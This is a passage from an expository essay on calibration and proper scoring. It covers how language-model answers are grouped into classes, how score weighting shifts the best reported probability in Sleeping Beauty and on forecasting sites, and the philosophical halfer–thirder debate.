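- **What training achieves.** They assume that a base model has almost no easily learned improvements left. An earlier theorem about small and slightly larger models gives this some support but does not establish it.
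- **Which adjustments are easy to learn.** They conjecture that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to fall in each class. They proved a weaker result: if the probability of ending in the top class is available at each point in the answer, a small extra circuit can compute the adjusted next-token probabilities. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but training might still fail to find it.

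The conjecture predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. They may not be calibrated when they reason step by step, because a model that has to work out a sum cannot predict its answer before doing the calculation. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after developers train a model with rewards or human preferences instead of the log score.

### What the experiments found

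Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at primary-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five example questions with answers, and they sampled 50 answers per question. Some prompts asked for a word or phrase, some for a full sentence and, on the mathematics problems, some for step-by-step reasoning. They ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

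Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary a lot on questions it gets wrong.

Instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the type of training matters. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had further training on preferences between answers.

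Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give a variety of wrong answers, the model's confidence is 0.6, but its most common answer is right. When that happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100 percent and confidence is far below it. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

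Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the conjecture more directly by giving five Qwen base models a small amount of extra training to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of their own final answers. The models that learned this well in a given answer style were also well calibrated in that style. The evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of questions, but it supports the proposed mechanism over a general rule that bigger models are better calibrated.

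These results are weak evidence of how far to trust the share of a chatbot's answers that agree, because chatbots are instruction-tuned and many reason before answering. The results also do not cover the probabilities that models state when asked.

### Calibrated by year and wrong by month

The theorem applies to every grouping function, but a model can be calibrated under one and badly miscalibrated under another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dates. On each, it gives one year a probability of 0.9 and one month in that year a probability of 0.8. The year is right on 90 questions and the month on 50. The model is perfectly calibrated when answers are grouped by year, but overconfident by 30 percentage points when they are grouped by month.

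A model can be well calibrated by month but overconfident by year. Suppose it gives its top month a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time, but gives the year containing that month 0.9. If the year is also wrong whenever the month is wrong, the year is right only half the time, and the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

A stronger form of calibration would carry over from months to years. Among questions that get the same probability distribution over months, each month would be correct as often as its probability implies. A year's probability is the sum of its months' probabilities, so it would be calibrated too. But Nakkiran and colleagues consider this too much to expect in general, and their experiments measure calibration only for the most probable class.

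A very coarse grouping makes calibration trivial. If the grouping function puts all possible answers in one class, every model has a confidence of 1 and is always right. Anyone who reports that a model is calibrated on open-ended questions therefore needs to state how they grouped the answers, just as a forecast needs a settlement rule.

### Using another model to group the answers

Researchers rarely group answers by hand when they have 50 for each of thousands of questions. For the factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-14B, judge whether pairs of answers agreed. They first had it shorten full-sentence answers, with instructions to leave a bare year or month unchanged and not to make up missing information. This left "1945" and "September 1945" as different strings, so the model had to judge whether they "agree on what the answer to the question is",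 and its instructions allow either decision.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that sorting answers into classes assumes sameness is transitive, meaning that if one answer matches two others, those two must match each other. Suppose the judging model labels "1945" as agreeing with both "May 1945" and "September 1945", but labels those two as disagreeing. No grouping can fit all three judgements.

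The result can then depend on the order of comparison. The method in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answer and compares each new answer with the most probable member of each existing class. Here it would start with "1945" and add both months to that class, for a total of 0.9. If it started with the two months, they would form separate classes, and the four "1945" answers could join either one, bringing September to 0.7 or May to 0.6.

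Another common method uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and groups two answers only if each implies the other. "September 1945" implies "1945" but not the reverse, so a strict application puts them in separate groups. These models also make plain mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested them on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity was only 0.29. Models that compare the general content of sentences had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other differed only in the key fact.

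Splitting paraphrases makes a model look too uncertain, while merging different answers makes it look too certain. Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that compares answers in light of the question, and it improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. To train it, they had a language model mark sampled answers as correct or incorrect, and assumed that all correct answers to a question belong in the same class. If the language model marks both "1945" and "September 1945" as correct, the replacement learns to merge them, so the marking now determines how precise an answer must be.

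More sophisticated grouping does not always help. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with a small model that checks whether one answer implies another. In an audit of 200 pairs that the model had merged, 8 percent of the merges were clearly wrong. The change also made every method based on agreement between answers slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

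### From phrases to the state of the world

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Matthew Dixon tried to turn the probability that a model's answer has a given meaning into the probability that the meaning is true. He first defines a short list of possible states, such as "urgent" and "routine" for a patient, and assigns phrases to each. Suppose "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both times.

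Dixon puts phrases that fit no declared state into a separate category and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Rescaling magnifies errors if that category is large. In his example, errors of 0.03 in assigning and measuring the phrases can change the final probabilities by a total of up to 0.075 if the declared states cover 80 percent of the model's answers, and up to 0.30 if they cover 20 percent.

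Dixon then fits a correction on cases where the right probabilities are known. In the patient example, a total of 0.60 for urgent phrases might become a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent. He tested the method on two small OpenAI models, using 520 scenarios he constructed with exactly known probabilities for three states. He fitted the correction on 240 of them and kept 100 for the final test. Error ranges that should have covered the right answer 90 percent of the time covered it in 94 percent of the test scenarios for one model and 90 percent for the other. The spread of the model's phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty before the correction, but afterwards the correlation was 0.74.

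The results can still depend on the prompt. Adding up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning cancels out shifts between two ways of saying "urgent", but not a shift from "urgent" to "routine". In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, the estimates stayed within a preset margin after the prompt was reworded in 93.8 percent of cases for one model and 100 percent for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 70.8 and 81.3 percent, although the prompt contained the same information. A correction fitted to one layout may therefore be wrong for another.

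Repeating the question would not reveal a mistake in the grouping, because each repetition uses the same grouping. In Dixon's main experiment, variation between repeated measurements made up less than 2 percent of the squared error. The models had to choose from a few fixed codes, so the experiment does not show that the method works on free text.

### Who should choose the grouping

For some types of answers, it is easy to decide which ones count as the same. *SAGE* (2026) compares multiple-choice answers by their option labels, numbers after putting them in a standard format, and formulas by mathematical equivalence.

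Free text requires more judgement. The grouping instructions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) treat "I think it's Jupiter" as the same answer as "Jupiter". This makes sense for counting how often a model names Jupiter, but it discards the doubt the model expressed. The instructions also treat "Paris" and "The capital of France" as the same. Both answer "Where is the Louvre?", but "The capital of France" doesn't answer "What is the capital of France?" For this reason, *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines two texts as equivalent if they give the same answer to the question asked.

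The researcher running the evaluation usually decides which answers count as the same, and may have different aims from the person asking the question. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers to questions about images, can group answers by a similarity threshold, which it tunes automatically to give the best detection score. This is sensible for a detector, but the share of answers in a group is then the probability of an event that nobody chose for its meaning. A different set of test questions might also have produced a different threshold. Dixon instead fixed his states and phrases before looking at the final test data, and compared changing them afterwards to adjusting a laboratory scale after seeing the desired result.

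A researcher who cares about the month can avoid much of the problem by asking, "In which month and year did Japan formally surrender?" The researcher must then sample new answers, because regrouping the four original answers of "1945" cannot reveal which month the model would have named.

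## How the counting of scores changes the best answer

After fixing the wording of a question and the grouping of its answers, an evaluator still has to decide how many times each report counts. The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score assumed that a report counts once whatever the outcome. If it counts more often in one outcome than in another, the best answer is a number other than the honest probability, even when everyone agrees on what the event is and how likely it is.

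### Sleeping Beauty

The simplest example is a thought experiment in which researchers put a volunteer called Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan but cannot tell one waking from another. Each time she wakes, they ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

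According to *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (Walleghem, 2024), Adam Elga first wrote down the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2000 and credited it to Robert Stalnaker and Arnold Zuboff. Philosophers still disagree about whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. It is much easier to determine which reported probability earns the best score, because that depends only on how the researchers count the scores.

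Beauty has no way to tell the wakings apart, so she gives the same report r at each one. If the researchers apply the Brier score at every waking and add up the results, she receives one penalty of (1 − r)² after heads and two penalties of r² after tails. Her expected total is

½(1 − r)² + ½ · 2r² = ½(1 − r)² + r²

The slope of this expression is 3r − 1, so the best report is 1/3.

The researchers could instead count each experiment once, by averaging the two penalties after tails. The expected penalty is then

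½(1 − r)² + ½r²

The slope is now 2r − 1, and the best report is 1/2. Kierland and Monton (2005) obtained both results in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*. They describe 1/3 as the answer for someone who wants to minimise her total expected inaccuracy, and 1/2 as the answer for someone who wants to minimise the average.

The log score gives the same two best answers. If every waking counts, the expected penalty is −½ ln r − ln(1 − r). Its slope is zero when 1 − r = 2r, so the penalty is lowest at r = 1/3. If each experiment counts once, the expected penalty is −½ ln r − ½ ln(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 1/2. The table compares the two reports.

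| Report | Brier, every waking | Brier, once per experiment | Log, every waking | Log, once per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1.040 | 0.693 |

How scores are counted matters even if the forecaster never sees a score. The blog post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* includes a simulation of 100,000 experiments in which the coin had landed heads at 33.2 percent of the wakings and in 50.2 percent of the experiments. An evaluator who pooled the reports from every waking would conclude that a forecaster who always said 0.5 overestimated heads by about 17 percentage points. A language model that answers the same question in several separate conversations is in a similar position to Beauty, because it can't tell from the prompt how many times the evaluator has asked.

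### The general rule

The same calculation works for any event and any method of counting. As before, y is the result, 1 or 0. The *score weight* w is the number of times a report counts, or how heavily it counts, and it may depend on the outcome. Write S(r, 1) for the penalty on a report r if the event occurs and S(r, 0) for the penalty if it does not. The expected weighted penalty is

E[wy] S(r, 1) + E[w(1 − y)] S(r, 0)

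Now define

q* = E[wy] / E[w]

Dividing the expected penalty by E[w], which does not depend on r, gives

q* S(r, 1) + (1 − q*) S(r, 0)

This is the penalty that a forecaster with a credence of q* would expect if every outcome counted once. A strictly proper rule makes q* that forecaster's unique best report, so it is also the unique best report here. The same argument works for any strictly proper S, so switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't change the answer. The argument requires that the weights are never negative, that their average is positive and finite, and that they do not depend on the report.

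For Beauty, the weight is 1 after heads and 2 after tails. E[wy] is 1/2 and E[w] is 3/2, so the best report, q*, is 1/3. If the researchers woke her N times after tails and counted every waking, the best report would be 1/(N + 1). The blog post *sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* also extends Kierland and Monton's two results to every strictly proper rule.

The effect is easier to see in odds. If p is the true probability, then

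q*/(1 − q*) = p/(1 − p) × (average weight if Yes)/(average weight if No)

The counting multiplies the odds in the best report by the ratio of a score's average weight when the event happens to its average weight when it doesn't. A weight that varies for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a server fault that deletes one answer in ten at random, doesn't change the best report. An evaluator who knows the ratio can recover the original probability, but only if the forecaster adjusted for the counting. For example, if the ratio is 1/2, a report of 1/3 converts back to 1/2.

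*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the corresponding result for forecasts of a quantity, such as inflation, and credits it to Gneiting and Ranjan. The forecaster does best by multiplying the true probability density at each value by the weight the score gets when that value occurs, then rescaling the result to total 1. In an extreme case, people judge forecasters only after a disaster. Forecasts then carry no weight when the disaster does not happen, so the best report is a probability of 1 for the disaster, whatever the evidence.

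Lerch and colleagues simulated this problem with one forecaster who used the right distribution and another who shifted it two and a half standard deviations too high. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores for whether the quantity falls below each possible threshold, so lower is better. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster scored 0.46 and the second 2.05. When they kept only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the second forecaster scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

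Evaluators can emphasise disasters without this distortion. Lerch and colleagues also used a version of the score that counts only high thresholds, but counts them whatever the outcome. The good forecaster won again, with 0.018 against 0.575. For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can similarly give important questions more weight before anyone knows the answers. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) notes that adding weights may still change which of two imperfect forecasts ranks higher, even if the weighted rule is proper.

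### Questions that close early

Forecasting sites often score a forecast every day until the forecaster changes it. Many questions close as soon as the event happens, so the number of scored days depends on the outcome.

Consider the question "Will the two companies announce a merger within 180 days?" A forecaster gives an announcement a probability of 0.5 and expects it on day 60 if it comes at all. The question therefore stays open for 60 days if the answer is Yes and 180 days if it is No. If he enters one report r and leaves it there, his expected total Brier score is

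½ · 60(1 − r)² + ½ · 180r² = 30(1 − r)² + 90r²

The best report is 30/(30 + 90) = 0.25. It has an expected total of 22.5, compared with 30 for the honest report of 0.5.

The distortion disappears if he makes a fresh report each day and the site adds up the daily scores. During the first 60 days, the question is open whichever way it will end, so each day's report counts equally under Yes and No, and his best report is 0.5. From day 61, he knows that the announcement did not come, and his best report is 0. The expected total falls to 15, all of it from the first 60 days. In general, the forecaster knows that the question is open when he makes the day's report, so the weight no longer depends on anything he is uncertain about. His best report is the probability of Yes given that the question is still open.

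This also explains the 0.25. The best standing report is the average of the honest daily reports over the scored days. The site scores 120 days on average. The honest probability is 0.5 on the first sixty and 0 on the later days, which add another sixty on average, so the best standing report is 0.25.

A site might try to correct the imbalance by dividing the total by the number of days the question was open. This works for a standing report, because its total weight is then the same under both answers. But it distorts fresh reports. Each of the first 60 days has a weight of 1/60 if the answer is Yes and 1/180 if it is No, which triples the odds of Yes in the best report. The table gives the best report on the merger during those 60 days.

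| | Daily scores added up | Daily scores averaged over the days open |
|---|---|---|
| One standing report | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A fresh report each day | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgement Open and related sites averaged in this way. In their example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if not. The best report for those two weeks is

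0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74

A forecaster who believes 10 percent should therefore say 74 percent. Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1 percent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and say the best report is 99.86 percent. This is an error, since their own formula gives about 88 percent, but that is still far above 1 percent.

These sites also compared each forecaster's score with the crowd's. This does not help, because the forecaster's report does not affect the crowd's score, so subtracting that score does not change his best report.

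It is less clear how much the rule affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand, where they thought the crowd's early probabilities were too high. A single question is weak evidence, and they doubt forecasters were exploiting the rule deliberately. The company behind Good Judgement Open told them it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during an earlier US intelligence forecasting programme, but the other participants voted against a correction. The company's private platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule.

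Sempere and Lawsen propose dividing the score by the number of days the site planned to keep the question open. This number is the same whatever the outcome, so forecasters again do best by reporting their current beliefs each day. Questions that close early then count for less, which surprised new Metaculus users so often that the site added an explanation to its help page.

Metaculus adopted time-averaged scores in 2016 to reward forecasters for being right early and for as long as possible. Its announcement, *New scoring system*, also presented the change as a fix for how it treated early resolutions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says scores are averaged over "the lifetime of the question". If this means the planned lifetime, the rule is proper for fresh reports, and Sempere and Lawsen reported in 2021 that Metaculus did not shorten the averaging period when a question resolved early.

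### When a reward is worth more in one outcome

A forecaster may care more about a good score in one outcome than in another, even if the evaluator counts both equally. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) show that the probabilities people give can depend on what they stand to gain or lose elsewhere, as well as on the payments for giving them. The chapter goes back to a 1988 paper by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler.

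Imagine paying a farmer one dollar minus his Brier score for a forecast of rain. He thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. If it stays dry, his crop fails and an extra dollar is worth three times as much to him. The value of the dollar acts as a score weight, so his best report is

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 1/3

The forecaster is using his forecast as a small insurance policy that pays him more when he needs the money, without meaning to mislead anyone about the weather. The distortion would disappear if his wealth, apart from the payment, did not depend on whether it rained. An evaluator can reduce it by choosing forecasters who have nothing at stake in the event, but may not know which forecasters those are.

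A forecaster may also value points more after one outcome than after the other. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The question could resolve Yes at any time and earn him many points, but a No would probably take years, and he wrote that "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". If he gave a lawsuit a probability of 0.3 and valued points after a No at a fifth of points after a Yes, his best report would be 0.68.

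The formula for q* does not cover every effect of this kind, because the value of a reward can also depend on its size. A forecaster who dislikes risk moves his report towards 0.5, where he earns the same amount whether or not the event happens. For example, suppose the payment is again one dollar minus the Brier score, and his satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If he believes the probability is 0.80, he will report about 0.74.

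Prizes for the top places have the opposite effect, because a forecaster who needs to beat everyone else benefits from taking risks. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which one competitor knew the right distribution for every answer. That competitor finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3 percent of the time when distorting two of the forecasts.

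They suggest awarding the prize by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. If each extra point earns the same number of tickets and every ticket has the same chance of winning, each point adds the same amount to the probability of winning. This solves both problems but not the farmer's, because the prize would still be worth more to him in a drought.

### A checklist for evaluators

Each check below tests whether a report's weight depends on an outcome that the forecaster did not know when making the report.

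- **Repeated samples.** Asking a model the same number of times on every question is harmless. Asking again only after a wrong answer, and keeping every attempt, is not. If the model repeats its answer on two retries, each mistake counts three times, and a model that is right 70 percent of the time gets its best score by stating a confidence of 0.44. Evaluators should fix the number of samples in advance, or divide each question's weight equally among its samples. Forecasting sites face the same issue when people revise their forecasts, and Good Judgement Open and its relatives counted only the last update of each day.

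- **Duplicated questions.** An event that happens attracts more news coverage than one that doesn't, so an automated writer working from later articles may produce more questions about it. If an event with a probability of 0.20 leads to four copies of a question when it happens and one when it does not, the best report on each copy is 0.50. Evaluators can remove the duplicates, as FutureSearch did, or give each group of them a total weight of one. They can also choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

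- **Early closing.** The simplest solution is to collect one report from every model at the same time and score it once, when the question settles. Metaculus considers one-off scoring suitable for events at which all the forecasters predict simultaneously, and most tests of language models fit that description. Evaluators who want daily scores should collect a new forecast each day, and divide by the planned number of days rather than the actual number.

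- **Totals and averages.** Dividing by the total number of scores does not necessarily correct the counting. If researchers run Beauty's experiment once and average over her wakings, the best report is 1/2. If they run it twice and average over all the wakings together, there is a 1/4 chance of two heads, when every waking is a heads waking, and a 1/2 chance of one head and one tail, when a third of them are. The best report is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12. With ten experiments it is about 0.35, and it approaches 1/3 as the number grows. An evaluator who wants each experiment to count once must average within each experiment first, and then across experiments.

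The choice between totals and averages also affects which questions people answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability is between 0.20 and 0.80, even if they know the probability exactly. Sempere and Lawsen proved this from the fact that honestly reporting a probability q gives an expected score of q(1 − q). Totaling the points people earn relative to the crowd instead encourages them to answer every question, because they can gain by copying the crowd. One of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months this way.

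Two of their remedies also suit tests of language models. The evaluator can require an answer to every question, or fill in the crowd's median where a forecaster has given none. The second is useful when a model refuses to answer. If the evaluator left out refusals, the model could improve its average score by answering only the easy questions.

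## Whether a payoff shows which event was meant

Sleeping Beauty's best report on heads is 1/2 if the researchers count her score once per experiment, and 1/3 if they count it at every waking. But scoring her at every waking may not mean that the researchers are asking about an event with a probability of 1/3. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether payoffs can settle what Beauty should believe, usually using bets rather than scores.

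### The case for 1/3 and the case for 1/2

Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in a 2000 paper. The simplest argument for that answer is about frequency. In 100 experiments, Beauty wakes about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings follow heads (Winkler 2017, *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*).

Elga's main argument doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. When Beauty wakes, it could be Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could wait until that night to toss the coin. The two Monday situations are therefore equally likely. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she could not tell Monday from Tuesday, so the two tails situations are equally likely too. All three situations therefore have a probability of 1/3, and since only one of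 them has heads, the probability of heads is 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind. Lewis gave Monday after heads a probability of 1/2 and each tails situation 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday, and her probability for heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This is strange because the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet, in which case she is 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads.

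Elga's answer is also strange, because Beauty's probability for heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 without her obviously learning anything new. Some of its defenders accept this. Others say that being awake now is new information, since she would be asleep on Tuesday after heads. Winkler describes a variant that supports them. The researchers wake Beauty on both days whatever the coin does, but if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, they tell her so after 15 minutes. Until then, the four combinations of day and coin result are equally likely. If she hears nothing after 15 minutes, she rules out Tuesday with heads, and the other three combinations have a probability of 1/3 each.

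Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers, and Winkler judges that the thirders are now the larger camp. A third group, the double-halfers, answer 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Yamada defends this answer in *Laying Sleeping Beauty to Rest* with a story about a prisoner who spends 50 weeks in Houston and 50 in Chicago. The prisoner wakes once in each Houston week and twice in each Chicago week, first in one prison and then in a second, and he never remembers earlier wakings. Yamada says that the prisoner should give Houston a probability of 1/2 on waking, and that learning he is not in the second Chicago prison should not change this, because it rules out none of the Chicago weeks. A thirder would count wakings instead. Of the prisoner's 150 wakings, 50 are in Houston and 50 are in the second Chicago prison, so ruling out that prison raises his probability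 for Houston from 1/3 to 1/2.

### One event or two

Groisman (2007) argues in *The end of Sleeping Beauty’s nightmare* that 1/2 and 1/3 are both correct because they are the probabilities of different events. Groisman replaces Beauty with a machine that tosses a fair coin many times. After heads it puts one green ball in a box, and after tails it puts in two red ones. On each toss, the probability that a green ball goes in is 1/2. If the machine later draws a ball at random from the full box, the probability that the ball is green is 1/3.

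The first event corresponds to "the coin landed heads" and the second to "this waking is a heads-waking", meaning one that follows heads. The 1/3 comes from the weighted formula for the best report. Each toss adds on average half a green ball and one and a half balls in total, and (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

The obvious objection is that the researchers ask only about the coin. Beauty knows that, at any given waking, the coin landed heads if and only if the waking is a heads-waking. Luna, in *Sleeping Beauty*, thinks Groisman failed to end the debate because most people accept that someone who knows two statements are either both true or both false should be equally confident of each. Elga used this principle to derive the probability of heads from the probability that the coin landed heads and it is Monday. Winkler doubts that most mathematicians would let equivalent events have different probabilities.

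The ball machine does not answer this objection, because its two events are not equivalent. A green ball can go in on one toss, and a red ball from another toss can come out later. If the machine tosses only once before drawing, the two events are equivalent, and each has probability 1/2. Beauty's waking always results from the one toss in her experiment, so halfers can argue that the single-toss machine is the better model. Thirders can reply that nobody draws her waking from a box, and that Elga's symmetry argument works for a single experiment.

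This is a dispute about *event individuation*, which means deciding what makes two descriptions refer to the same event or different ones. If an outcome is a whole run of the experiment, both descriptions refer to the run with heads, which is one of two outcomes with a probability of 1/2 each. If an outcome is a single waking, both refer to the Monday waking after heads, which is one of three outcomes, and a thirder gives each a probability of 1/3. For Groisman, an event is not fully defined until somebody specifies the setup, so changing the list of outcomes changes the event.

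Luna defends unequal probabilities in a similar way. The coin's result is a fact about how the world is, while "this waking" also depends on where Beauty is in it. Luna argues that one list of outcomes cannot always include both kinds of possibility, so the principle of equal confidence can fail.

To show why the 1/3 does not apply to the coin, Luna compares Beauty with someone who learns of a coincidence. One person tosses a fair coin, and another draws at random from three cards, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails". If you learn that the coin and the card match, three equally likely cases remain, and the coin landed heads in one of them. The probability of heads has fallen to 1/3 because a match was more likely after tails. Beauty's waking was certain to match her coin, so she learns nothing about the coin from the match.

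People who agree that there are two events can still disagree about which one the researchers asked about. Groisman thinks a question put to Beauty when she wakes is about the waking, so Beauty should answer 1/3, while Luna thinks it is about the coin, so Beauty should answer 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time* (2016) traces the whole dispute to two natural readings of the phrase "landed heads".

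### Asking what the number is for

Some people who discuss the problem online refuse to choose a reading. They argue that a number can only be right for some purpose, so Beauty should ask how the researchers will use her answer, and that nothing is left to dispute once the researchers have stated the payoff. If the researchers pay her $1 for a correct guess at each waking, always guessing tails earns an average of $1 per experiment and always guessing heads earns $0.50. If they pay for only one guess per experiment, both guesses earn an average of $0.50.

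Halfers and thirders can both accept this arithmetic. But Elga's symmetry argument and Lewis's argument from the lack of news are about what Beauty should believe, and neither involves a payoff. A defender of the payoff view can reply that a belief with no effect on any decision isn't worth arguing about. Even so, payoffs cannot replace probabilities altogether, because the averages of $1 and $0.50 already depend on the coin having a one-half probability of landing heads.

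The blog post *Beauty and the Bets* quotes a more careful version from the wiki of the forum LessWrong, in which the payoff determines only which probability Beauty should act on. A person can act as if a probability is 1/3 without believing that it is.

### One bet, several beliefs

Yamada illustrates the difference with a die. You bet a dollar that it will land on an even number, and you may double your stake after you win. The bet is fair if it pays a profit of 50 cents per dollar staked, because you are equally likely to lose one dollar or to win 50 cents on each of two. An ordinary bet with the same profit would be fair if the event had a probability of 2/3, but the option to double gives you no reason to think an even number is more likely. If you may double only when a device gives a signal, which happens with probability c, the fair profit per dollar staked is 1/(1 + c) dollars. It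 falls from $1 to 50 cents as c rises from 0 to 1, while the probability of an even number stays at 1/2.

Beauty's bet on tails is similar, since she makes it once after heads and twice after tails. Luna reports that Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb used this fact in 2006 to argue that Beauty can rationally have a credence of 1/2 in heads and still bet as if it were 1/3.

They were replying to Christopher Hitchcock, among others. In 2004 Hitchcock had constructed a Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that they would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Abramowitz (2025) gives the details in *Sleeping Kelly*. On Sunday, Beauty can win slightly more than $15 if the coin lands tails, or lose $15 if it lands heads. At each waking, she can win slightly more than $10 if it landed heads, or lose $10 if it landed tails. If she always gives heads a probability of 1/2 and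 considers each bet alone, she accepts them all. After heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and after tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she ends up about $5 poorer either way.

A halfer can avoid the loss by noticing that the waking bet costs $20 in total after tails. She then refuses the bet, because its expected value is about ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −$5. *Beauty and the Bets* notes that the expected value of a bet depends on probabilities multiplied by gains. The second bet after tails must be counted in one of these factors, but either will do. The halfer keeps the probability at 1/2 and counts two gains, while the thirder raises the probability of tails to 2/3 and counts one.

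Yamada objects that a thirder who knows about the second bet should count it too, and would then accept a profit of only 25 cents on a $1 bet on tails. Whether she should count it depends on her decision theory. Under *causal decision theory*, she considers only what her present choice causes, so she leaves the other bet out. Under *evidential decision theory*, she may also treat her choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking, and so count both bets. The table shows the fair profit in each case.

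| Credence in heads | Bets counted after tails | Fair profit | Credence an observer would infer from the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | one | $1.00 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | two | $0.50 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | one | $0.50 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | two | $0.25 | 1/5 |

An observer who sees Beauty accept a profit of 50 cents cannot tell whether her credence in heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

*Beauty and the Bets* still favors 1/2 because of how a thirder would treat earlier bets. If Beauty bets on heads at even odds on Sunday and wakes with a credence of 1/3, the bet now looks bad, and she might pay a small fee to cancel it. She would pay in every experiment and gain nothing on average. To avoid this, a thirder has to assign only half of the bet's value after tails to each waking, which the post considers an unnecessary complication. A commenter replied that people can choose how to split the product of probability and gain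 between the two factors, so the complication is at most a practical or aesthetic drawback.

### Leaving out "today"

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues avoid asking how likely it is that today is Monday. Winkler reports that they object to Elga's treatment of "it is Monday" and "it is Tuesday" as mutually exclusive events. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, an earlier post in the same series as *Beauty and the Bets*, similarly objects that mutually exclusive events cannot both happen in one run of an experiment, but Beauty wakes on both days after tails.

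Their alternative is an event that either happens or does not happen during the whole experiment, namely that Beauty at some point has exactly the experience she is having now. Winkler's example of a detail that might vary is her indigestion. Let p be the probability of that exact experience at any one waking. Let c be the probability that, after tails, one waking repeats the experience if the other has it. The experience occurs at least once with probability p after heads and 2p − pc after tails. Given that it occurs, the probability of heads is

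p / (p + 2p − pc) = 1/(3 − c)

If the two wakings are certain to be identical, c is 1 and the answer is 1/2. If they are almost certain to differ in some detail, c is close to 0 and the answer is close to 1/3. If c is 1/2, the answer is 0.4. Cisewski and colleagues conclude that both famous answers, and every number between them, can be defended, depending on what is assumed about Beauty's experiences.

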